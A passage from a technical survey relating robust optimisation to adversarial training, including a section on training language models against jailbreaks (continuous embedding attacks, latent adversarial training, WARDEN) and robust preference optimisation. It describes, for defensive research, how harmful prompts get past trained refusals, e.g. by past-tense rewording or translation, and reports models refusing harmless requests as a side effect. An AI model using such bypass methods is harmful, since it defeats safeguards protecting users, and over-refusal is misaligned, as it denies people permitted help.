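This is a finite convex problem, even though the original problem ranges over all classifiers. Optimisation researchers call it a fair packing problem and have algorithms for it.

In the six-point example, the B point at 1.5 shares one constraint with the A point at 0 and another with the A point at 3. The classifier with the fewest errors gives the B point a probability of zero, which makes its cross-entropy infinite. The classifier with the lowest cross-entropy gives the B point 1/3 and the two A points 2/3 each, for an average loss of 0.318. The minimum error of 1/6 is also a lower bound on cross-entropy, since $-\log\psi$ is never below $1-\psi$, but it is only about half of 0.318.

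With two classes, some fixed rule is always optimal, but with three, a classifier that chooses labels at random can do better than any fixed rule. Suppose each class has one point, and the attacker can bring any two of them together but not all three. A fixed rule can protect at most one point, so its error is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses evenly between the two possible labels wherever two points can meet has an expected error of 1/2, if the attacker does not see the random choice.

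The number of groups grows quickly with the number of classes. García Trillos and García Trillos note that a program can leave out the large groups and still give a valid lower bound, though perhaps a weaker one.

### How far a sample can be trusted

Estimates of the lowest adversarial risk vary slightly from sample to sample. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) describes this variation with two central limit theorems. In its setting, the adversary faces a penalty that grows smoothly with distance, such as $(\|x-x'\|/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$, instead of a fixed limit, and classifiers may output probabilities.

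By duality, the lowest risk $\mathcal R$ equals 1 minus the average of an optimal function $g(x,y)$ over the data, which plays the same role as the guaranteed probabilities $\psi_i$. If only one such function is optimal for the population, then for a sample of size $n$

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\mathcal R_n-\mathbb E[\mathcal R_n]\big)\ \to\ \mathcal N\big(0,\operatorname{Var}[g(x,y)]\big).$$

The sample floor thus varies like an ordinary average. Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, the floor's standard deviation is at most about 0.005 for 10,000 data points.

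The formula applies only when $g$ is unique. In some two-class problems, adding a constant to $g$ on one class and subtracting it on the other leaves the risk unchanged but changes the variance, so the formula gives no single value. Kim and Kwon prove that $g$ is unique for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, as long as the optimal attack leaves part of some class unmatched.

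This theorem describes how the sample floor varies around its average, which may be lower than the population floor. In the second theorem, adding random noise, such as Gaussian noise, to the inputs removes this bias. The theorem gives the limiting distribution of the difference between the sample and population floors for the noisy data. An analyst could in principle use this distribution to build a confidence interval, but it would be for the floor with noisy inputs, not the original ones.

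Neither theorem covers the fixed-limit attack that most of the experiments use. Kim and Kwon explain why with an example of three equally likely classes, each at a single point, where the attacker can move the points just far enough to make them meet. The lowest risk is then 2/3, but if one point is even slightly farther away, the attacker can no longer make it meet the others, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3. A sample very close to the population can therefore have a very different lowest risk. Smooth costs avoid such jumps, and they come close to the fixed limit when the power $p$ is high.

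For smooth costs, Kim and Kwon also prove that as the sample grows, its best classifier approaches a best classifier for the population, at least along a subsequence. If the data have a finite third moment and $d\ge3$ features, this classifier's expected excess risk falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the sample size. With ten features, halving this bound takes about a thousand times as much data, and with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image the bound is useless. A second bound replaces $d$ with a measure of the data's intrinsic dimension, which may be much smaller if the images occupy only a thin part of the space.

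## Two kinds of robustness in language models

Researchers now train language models against two worst cases. Some use adversarial training to try to make a model refuse a harmful request however the user words it. Others use distributionally robust optimisation because the human judgements in the training data may differ from those of the model's eventual users.

### No natural ball around a prompt

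An attacker of an image classifier may change each pixel only by an amount small enough that the picture still shows the same thing. A token cannot be changed slightly in this way, and the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. For example, inserting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while translating a request changes every word but preserves its meaning.

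The attacker also has no reason to stay close to an original prompt. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image classifier should keep its answer when the input changes slightly, whereas a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt.

An uncertainty set could instead contain every string of a given length that an attacker might add to a request. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against added strings in 2024, but finding one string took hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

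### Moving the embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and these numbers can change by small amounts. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore let the opponent move the embeddings. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of a harmful prompt $x$, $y$ a refusal and $\hat y$ a harmful answer. The opponent looks for

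$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every token } i}\ \log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)\Big]-\mathbb E_{(x_u,y_u)}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big].$$

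The first average makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. The second covers ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$, because without it the model may learn to refuse everything. The opponent maximises only the probability of the harmful answer, while the model also has to raise the probability of the refusal. Because their objectives differ, as in Robey and colleagues' game for image classifiers, even the first average is not exactly an adversarial risk.

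The method, called CAT, finds $\delta^*$ by gradient search. The whole training run of Mazeika and colleagues takes 299 times as many passes through the network as CAT's. In a later replication, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, with CAT (*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, 2026). The average success rate of four kinds of harmful prompt fell from 85% to 10%, and the model still answered all 40 harmless test requests.

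This result is surprising because the uncertainty set probably contains no real prompts except the original. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, but two token embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other are about 140% of that length apart. Adding a string also makes the prompt longer, which moving the existing embeddings cannot do. Even a certified bound over the ball would therefore not cover such a prompt, and the evidence that the protection carries over comes from tests.

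Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, try to explain why the robustness gained from continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs embeddings, carries over to attacks on the prompt itself. In their simplified model, a prompt is a list of solved regression problems $(x_i,\,w^\top x_i)$ followed by an unsolved one, and a transformer without the usual nonlinear steps predicts the missing answer. The opponent moves the embeddings of the examples during training, but alters the last few examples themselves in the test. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the test risk that falls as the training radius grows, and they say that this "clearly explains" why CAT works on real prompts. However, the inputs in their model are vectors of real numbers, so the theorem doesn't address the discrete tokens that make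 the question hard. A lower upper bound also doesn't prove that the risk itself is lower.

The theorem's bound is small when the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs in different directions, are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore penalise the variance of these values during training, and report a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six language models.

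### Moving the internal activations

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. Let $f$ be the part of the model before a chosen layer and $g$ the part after it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big),$$

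where $\ell$ is small when the model is likely to give the answer in question. Here the two players do share one objective. The paper's version perturbs the model at four depths, with a limit of 6.0 and 16 gradient steps for each attack.

The usual argument for perturbing activations, repeated in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), is that deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly, so robustness there may last better than robustness to changed inputs. But the perturbation budget becomes harder to interpret, because nobody can say which prompts correspond to a distance of 6.0 in the activations. With images, anyone can look at the result of changing every pixel by 8 out of 255.

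The same tool can make a model robust to harmless variation. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) perturbs activations so that a model answers consistently when users reword a question.

### A ball around the preference data

Developers also train language models on comparisons. Each comparison $z$ contains a prompt $x$, two answers and a label recording which answer a person preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer $a$ and lowers that of the rejected answer $b$, relative to a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its margin and loss are

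$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\right],\qquad \ell(\theta;z)=\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, are concerned that preferences vary between regions and groups and change over time. They replace the average loss over the data $P_n$ with a robust risk,

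$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P_n)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big],$$

where $D$ is either the Wasserstein distance or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that robust control has the same template, with uncertainty about how a system will behave in place of uncertainty about preferences.

With the KL divergence, the opponent can only reweight the comparisons. Its weights are proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on comparison $i$ and a smaller $\tau$ means a stronger opponent. At $\tau=0.005$, the smallest value in the experiments, a comparison whose loss is 0.01 higher gets about seven times the weight. This reweighting helps if the high losses come from people whom the data underrepresent, but it may do harm if they come from careless labelling, because training then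 concentrates on the mistakes.

The Wasserstein version uses a 2022 theorem by Rui Gao and colleagues, which approximates the order-2 robust risk for small radii as

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell(\theta;z_i)+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z_i)\|_2^2}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_z$ requires continuous data, but tokens are discrete. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues therefore take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, as Xhonneux and colleagues do. But the embeddings represent only the text of the prompt and answers, and the label stays fixed. So the penalty protects against small movements of the text in embedding space, although it was meant to protect against changes in what people prefer.

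In one experiment, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, on preferences that gave 90% of the weight to expressing fear and 10% to expressing anger. They then shifted the weight in the test preferences towards anger. DPO did best near the original mixture but got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable.

They also trained larger Llama models and tested them on general benchmarks. The table shows scores between 0 and 1.

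| Model and training | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, Wasserstein | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, KL | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion, KL ($\tau=0.01$) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

These gains are weaker evidence than the GPT-2 experiment because the benchmarks measure skills rather than agreement with a different group of people. The comparison also omits the models' scores before preference training. A mathematics score of 0.03 suggests that ordinary DPO may have damaged the 8-billion-parameter model. If so, the robust version may just have done less damage.

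The robust methods may need more data than ordinary DPO. For a simplified class of models, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated parameters falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ for the robust methods and $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, where $n$ is the sample size. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better proof would close the gap.

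### Uncertain labels

A preference label has only two possible values, so an uncertainty set for labels can be defined without measuring the distance between texts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that the prompts and answers are reliable and treats only the preferences as uncertain. It argues that more data will reduce uncertainty about the text but will not settle disagreements between people.

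*TPO* (2026) puts a Wasserstein ball around the label and obtains an exact formula. Suppose the opponent may flip a label with probability at most $\rho$. Flipping it changes the loss from $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to $\log(1+e^{m})$, a difference of exactly $m$. The opponent flips only when this raises the loss, so the worst expected loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big)+\rho\max(0,m).$$

This is a robust counterpart in the classical sense, because a simple penalty has replaced the inner maximum. The penalty also changes what the model learns. On a single comparison, the ordinary DPO loss always falls as the margin $m$ grows, whereas the robust loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ when $\rho$ is below one half. With $\rho=0.1$, the best margin is about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the recorded preference.

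### Why one kind of robustness need not bring the other

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* assumes that the prompt is reliable, but a user who wants harmful output controls the prompt. A KL opponent also cannot add a new prompt. CAT treats the same refusal as correct under every attack, so it does not protect against wrong labels or against differences between what users want and what the labellers wanted.

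A small example shows how the two differ. Suppose the data come from two equally large groups of users. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on one group and 0.9 on the other, and moving the embeddings does not change either loss. Model B has a loss of 0.5 on both groups, but an attack raises both to 0.9. An opponent limited to a KL ball of radius 0.1 can put about 72% of the weight on one group.

| Opponent | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
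|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moves the embeddings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reweights the groups | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Does both | 0.68 | 0.9 |

The embedding opponent favours model A and the reweighting opponent favours model B, although the two models have the same standard risk.

The experiments leave the practical question open because neither study tested both shifted preferences and hostile prompts. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues tested the first, Zhang and colleagues tested the second, and both groups tested general skills. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also covers perturbations, distribution shift and hostile prompts to language models in separate parts.

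### Combining the two opponents

The closest meeting of the two lines is a method called WARDEN, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026. It puts a KL ball around a set of harmful prompts, each with a safe and a harmful answer, and uses the loss after an attack on the embeddings. If $L_i$ is that loss for prompt $i$, training minimises

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac1n\sum_i\exp\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big\},$$

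where $\rho$ is the radius of the ball and $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. This is almost the formula that Birrell and Shen studied for an opponent who both moves and reweights data, and Jeremiah Birrell is an author of both papers. Here the opponent moves the embeddings.

WARDEN can be added to CAT or to CAPO, a second method from Xhonneux and colleagues. CAPO treats the safe answer as preferred and the harmful one as rejected. Its loss is $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, where $h$ is the DPO margin without the factor $\beta$, and only the trained model receives the attacked prompt. Both papers print this loss with a minus sign, which must be a slip, since minimising the negated loss would push the margin away from its target. Adversarial training and preference training therefore already share a form of loss, although they do not share an adversary.

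The next table gives the average success rate of harmful prompts and the share of harmless requests that the model answered. Each test used only 40 requests. In this table, WARDEN recomputes $\lambda$ at every step, except in the row marked "learned", where training adjusts it gradually.

| Model and training | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.00% | 100% |
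| Mistral-7B, CAT with WARDEN | 5.75% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO with WARDEN | 20.63% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO with WARDEN | 12.13% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT with WARDEN (learned) | 0.00% | 65% |

Reweighting usually made the models harder to misuse, but part of the gain may come from refusing more often. Zhang and colleagues discuss this problem for Llama-3-8B, but the number of harmless requests answered fell further on Zephyr-7B, to 19 out of 40. The strength of the reweighting also matters. With $\lambda$ fixed at 5, CAPO with WARDEN on Mistral-7B let through 53.6% of harmful prompts, more than CAPO alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to known attacks does not guarantee protection against very different ones.

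Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues deal with prompts missing from the training set. They observe that models trained against optimised attacks still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. To address this, they use a second language model to generate many prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer, then run CAT on those prompts. For each of about 100 kinds of harmful request, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective.

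They prove that if the adversarial loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of $\eta$ (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the two adversarial risks differ by at most $2M\eta$. The method trains on one generated distribution, not on the worst one in a ball, but the proof uses only the distance. The result therefore covers every distribution of prompts within $\eta$ of the generated one, and so bounds a robust risk whose loss is the adversarial loss. The experiments depart from the theorem because they keep only the most effective prompts, which changes the distribution. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues also set the radius of the embedding ball to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps.

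A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no paper that derives embedding-based adversarial training from robust preference training, or the reverse, or that proves a bound relating the two. WARDEN combines the two kinds of opponent but does not relate their separate risks.

If both methods used the same loss, data and distance between embeddings, the general inequalities between adversarial and robust risk would give a bound. For small radii, the gap between the order-2 robust risk and the adversarial risk would then be the radius times the difference between the root mean square and the mean of the gradient lengths, as in linear regression. In practice the conditions fail, because CAT trains on harmful prompts with fixed refusals, while robust DPO trains on people's choices between answers to ordinary requests. No such inequality holds for the KL version, even with the same data,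 because its opponent cannot change a prompt.

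## How far each community reads the other

The three reference lists compared here are a small, hand-picked sample, so they can suggest patterns but not establish them. Counting citations across thousands of papers would best measure how far the two communities read each other.

Two of the lists come from teams that include well-known optimisation researchers. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues wrote the 2026 paper on cyclically monotone attacks, and Bertsimas and colleagues designed the bounds aRUB and RUB. The third comes from the adversarial side, in Vorobeychik's *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short overview of the field as of 2023.

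| Paper | Founding work in robust optimisation | Early security work (Dalvi; Lowd and Meek; Biggio) | Deep-learning work (Szegedy; Goodfellow; Mądry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | El Ghaoui and Lebret's 1997 paper only | None | All three |
| Bertsimas and colleagues | The 2009 textbook, but none of the original papers | None | All three |
| Vorobeychik | None | All three | Goodfellow and Mądry |

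Both optimisation teams cite adversarial machine learning, but only the work that grew out of deep learning. Neither paper mentions the earlier work on spam, so a reader would conclude that adversarial examples began with Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. Vorobeychik does cite the security work, and he calls the training objective a "robust optimization problem", but he cites nothing from the field of robust optimisation.

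Earlier deep-learning researchers gave more credit to older work. Shaham and colleagues cited the robust optimisation textbook in 2015, and Mądry and colleagues traced their objective to Wald. Later authors may cite Mądry and colleagues for the whole idea. Bertolace and colleagues, who are engineers, call the relationship between the two fields "notably strong", yet credit Mądry and colleagues with unifying attacks and defences through robust optimisation.

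Researchers can also cite a result from the other field without recognising it as the kind of result their own field produces. In robust optimisation, a safe approximation is a solvable problem whose answer never understates the worst case. Wong and Kolter's bound for neural networks fits this description. Bertsimas and colleagues discuss the bound in their introduction, but a few pages later they write that robust counterparts or safe approximations for neural networks "have not yet been developed". They probably mean that nobody had derived one with the tools of robust optimisation. They also leave out Xu and colleagues' theorem on support vector machines, although they cite a survey that Xu's co-author Caramanis helped to write.

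### The same formula in a third field

Vorobeychik describes a similar gap between adversarial learning and strategic classification, which studies people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm. A college applicant who pays for test preparation faces almost the same problem as a spammer. Each must change the input $x$ by some $\delta$, at a cost $c(\delta)$ of at most $\varepsilon$, so that the classifier gives the decision they want. Vorobeychik finds the exchange of ideas between the fields "surprisingly limited". A 2021 paper on training classifiers against strategic applicants does not mention adversarial training, and he thinks work on strategic classification has had little effect on adversarial learning.

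The main mathematical difference is the cost function. Papers on strategic classification often use

$$c(\delta)=\max(0,\,v^\top\delta),$$

where $v$ is a known list of prices. This choice makes the robust classifier easy to find. If the college admits people on a score $w^\top x$ and $w$ is not a positive multiple of $v$, applicants can raise their score as far as they like at no cost. The college therefore has to score $v^\top x$. Applicants can then add at most $\varepsilon$ to their score, and the college raises its threshold by $\varepsilon$.

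Vorobeychik attributes the choice of cost function mainly to mathematical convenience, which also influenced the choice of ellipsoids in robust optimisation. He does think strategic classification has ideas of its own. For example, when a college has few places, each applicant's success depends on what the others do, so the problem can no longer be split into a separate search for each applicant.

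### Authors and places of publication

Some researchers have published in both fields. The clearest case is Laurent El Ghaoui, who helped to develop the robust counterpart in the 1990s. In 2019 he and five co-authors presented TRADES, an adversarial training method that builds on the link between adversarial risk and the decision boundary, at the machine-learning conference ICML. Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi presented the adversarial training method they developed with Sinha at a deep-learning conference in 2018, and published on distributionally robust optimisation in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021.

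In this sample, researchers moved mostly from optimisation and statistics towards deep learning. Daniel Kuhn, Dimitris Bertsimas and Dick den Hertog were all established optimisation researchers before they worked on adversarial training. Neither optimisation team cites a paper in an operations research journal by any of the founders of adversarial learning.

Researchers still work in different departments. aRUB and RUB have four authors, three in business schools or an operations research centre and one in a department of brain and cognitive sciences. Bertolace and colleagues work in engineering departments at Oxford and Southampton.

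Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' reference list shows the same division by place of publication. Most of the listed papers on Wasserstein balls appeared in journals such as *Operations Research*, *Mathematics of Operations Research* and *Mathematical Programming*, while those on attacks and defences appeared at conferences on machine learning, computer vision and security. Exceptions include a 2019 tutorial on Wasserstein methods in machine learning that Kuhn and others wrote for INFORMS, the American operations research society.

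### One objective under several names

The two communities have separate words for many of the same things.

| Robust optimisation | Adversarial learning | Shared meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty set | Perturbation set | The changes that the model must withstand |
| Nominal problem | Standard or natural training | Training with no changes allowed |
| Safe approximation | Certified or provable bound | A limit that never understates the worst case |
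| Price of robustness | Trade-off between robustness and accuracy | What protection costs when nothing goes wrong |

Some authors mix the two vocabularies. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, an optimisation team, use "Robust Optimization" to mean the average of per-point worst losses, citing the deep learning work of Mądry and colleagues. The term had a broader meaning in the 1990s. Bertolace and colleagues use "price of robustness", the title of Bertsimas and Sim's 2004 paper, to mean the extra training data that a robust classifier needs. Bertsimas and Sim used it to mean a worse value of the planner's objective.

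"Threat model" has no exact equivalent in robust optimisation, because it also covers what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has access to the model, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In robust optimisation, Wald's imaginary opponent always knows the decision, so an uncertainty set only needs to specify the possible changes.

### Proofs and failed attacks

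Researchers in robust optimisation rely on proofs that cover every case in a stated set, whereas most researchers in adversarial training rely on failed attacks, which are convincing evidence only if the attack suits the defence. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to one of a few values before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a PGD attack makes no progress. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, and may succeed easily.

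Both optimisation teams cite the 2018 paper in which Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner warned of this failure. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also adopt a test from adversarial machine learning, but they describe it in the language of proof. They write that the close agreement between their PGD and AutoAttack results "certifies" that the gain is genuine, although such agreement is not a certified bound.

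The team also took its attack budget from adversarial machine learning. Its theory penalises distance without setting a fixed limit, but its image test allows changes of length up to 0.5. The team calls this the "standard budget" and cites AutoAttack and RobustBench in support. Bertsimas and colleagues report both proven bounds and accuracy under attack, in separate tables.

Bertolace and colleagues offer a guarantee about future data. They let an attacker change a classifier's score by up to $\zeta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ training points, the error rate under attack is at most

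$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max\Big(0,\,2-\frac{y_i h(x_i)}{\zeta}\Big)+\frac2\zeta\,\mathfrak R_m+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the score and $\mathfrak R_m$ measures how well the family of classifiers can fit random labels. A training point adds nothing to the first term if its score is on the correct side by at least $2\zeta$, twice what it needs to survive the attack. With 60,000 images and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is only 0.006. The middle term is the obstacle for large networks, which can fit random labels well. A certificate for one test image avoids this term, but says nothing about the next image.

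Kim and Kwon, who work on optimal transport, apply yet another standard. They say that the usual per-point formulation "lacks mathematical rigor" because the worst loss near each point may be too irregular to average. They instead let the opponent choose a distribution. They also replace the neural network with the set of all measurable classifiers, and call the result a toy model. Their theorems are exact, but they describe the best possible classifier rather than a trained network.

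### Whether a norm ball describes an attacker

All these standards depend on the set of permitted changes. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected that few real attackers are limited to small changes within a norm ball. Vorobeychik largely agrees. He writes that researchers in malware detection commonly limit a norm of the change, though they know this misses the attacker's real constraint, which is to keep the malicious code working. Security papers tended to use the sum or the length of the changes, while vision papers tended to use the length or the largest change to a pixel. He attributes this difference to research conventions, not to any analysis of threats.

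The usual formula also counts attacks that nobody has a reason to make. Someone who writes a harmless file does not want it flagged as malware. Suppose that 1% of files are malicious and half of those could evade a detector with a small change, while a small change would get 10% of harmless files flagged. If the detector makes no errors on unchanged files, its adversarial risk is 0.005 + 0.099, or about 10%. The real exposure is 0.5%, because nobody will make the changes to harmless files. A developer who minimises the larger number will spend most of the effort on attacks that never happen.

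The min-max problem can, however, use sets other than a norm ball. In a network of people or computers, the limit can be the number of links that an attacker adds or removes. For malware, the attacker can be restricted to changing features in ways that leave the harmful code intact. Vorobeychik adds that adversarial training works with any method of generating the altered inputs, including a model of how human attackers behave. The objection therefore applies to the usual choice of set and the results measured on it, but not to training for a worst case.

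A more realistic set makes the optimisation methods harder to apply, because the dual-norm formulas and many of the certified bounds depend on the simple shape of the ball. If the set is a list of permitted edits to a program, the developer may have to go back to searching for bad inputs, with no proof that the search found the worst one.

### Managing attacks without a robust model

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, argues that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. It cites a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building them.

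Their argument begins with a cost comparison. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. If every attack fools the ordinary model, its average cost per prediction is

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p.$$

The robust model is assumed to make mistakes equally often on attacks and on ordinary inputs, so its average cost is

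$$\big(c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big)(1-A+z).$$

Setting the two equal gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z=\frac{p\,c_a\,A}{p\,c_a+(1-p)\,c_n}.$$

When the two kinds of error are equally harmful, this is $pA$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. Few robust image classifiers have come that close to the accuracy of their ordinary counterparts.

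Raff and colleagues acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic, and the result changes quickly when the costs differ. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss rises from 0.95 to 8.7 percentage points, and at a hundred times it rises to 48. Fraudulent loans could easily reach such ratios, because a bank may recover money lent by mistake but not money that a criminal has moved abroad.

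The formula also overstates the value of robust models, which still fail under many attacks. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network for CIFAR-10 lost 7.9 points of ordinary accuracy and misclassified 54% of attacked images. At a cost ratio of ten, a model with that failure rate justifies a loss of at most 4.6 points. A model that fails on a quarter of attacks, roughly the best result on RobustBench, justifies a loss of up to 7.6 points.

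Raff and colleagues then add the cost of training. They cite Mądry and colleagues for the claim that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Yet the seven-round attack in the cited paper makes each training step take only about eight times as much computation. The higher range fits Wong and Kolter's early certified training better. Training is paid for once, while the other terms are averages per prediction, so its cost has to be spread over all the predictions the model makes in its lifetime. An extra million dollars spread over 100 million predictions is one cent each. If the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy and both kinds of error cost the same, it saves money overall once an error costs more than about $2.22.

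Raff and colleagues also judge white-box attacks impractical against most companies, because an attacker with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, someone who can alter a medical scan undetected could alter the patient's record instead. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. The usual benchmarks assume full knowledge of the model, so they measure robustness to a threat that Raff and colleagues consider unlikely for an ordinary business.

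Against attackers with less access, Raff and colleagues recommend changes to the surrounding system. A company can require a credit card or a security key before it answers queries, retrain its model every few months so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of predictions. In one of the eight case studies, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face check at a Chinese tax office, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or registration in person. Either would have made the fraud much harder, even with the same face classifier.

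Another of their cases supports robust models. The anti-virus company Cylance used a list of trusted software to reduce false alarms. Outsiders worked out from the product which strings of text it treated as harmless, then added those strings to malicious files. The company could not restrict access because anyone could buy the program and study it, so Raff and colleagues regard robust learning as one of the few remedies available. They also recommend considering it for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other firms' products.

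Their judgement that attacks are rare is hard to check, because they rely on published cases and a successful evasion may leave no trace. A spam filter, for example, has no record of the spam it failed to recognise. They also expect attacks on models to become more common, because these will be the easiest route once companies have secured everything else. They defend research even on attacks that nobody has a motive to carry out, because it helps to show what a model has learned.

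Robust optimisers have a further reply, which does not involve an attacker. Bertsimas and colleagues note that their field has long dealt with rounding and with errors in carrying out a plan. If a database rounds every measurement to one decimal place, each true value lies within 0.05 of the recorded one, so a norm ball with a limit on each feature describes the uncertainty exactly.
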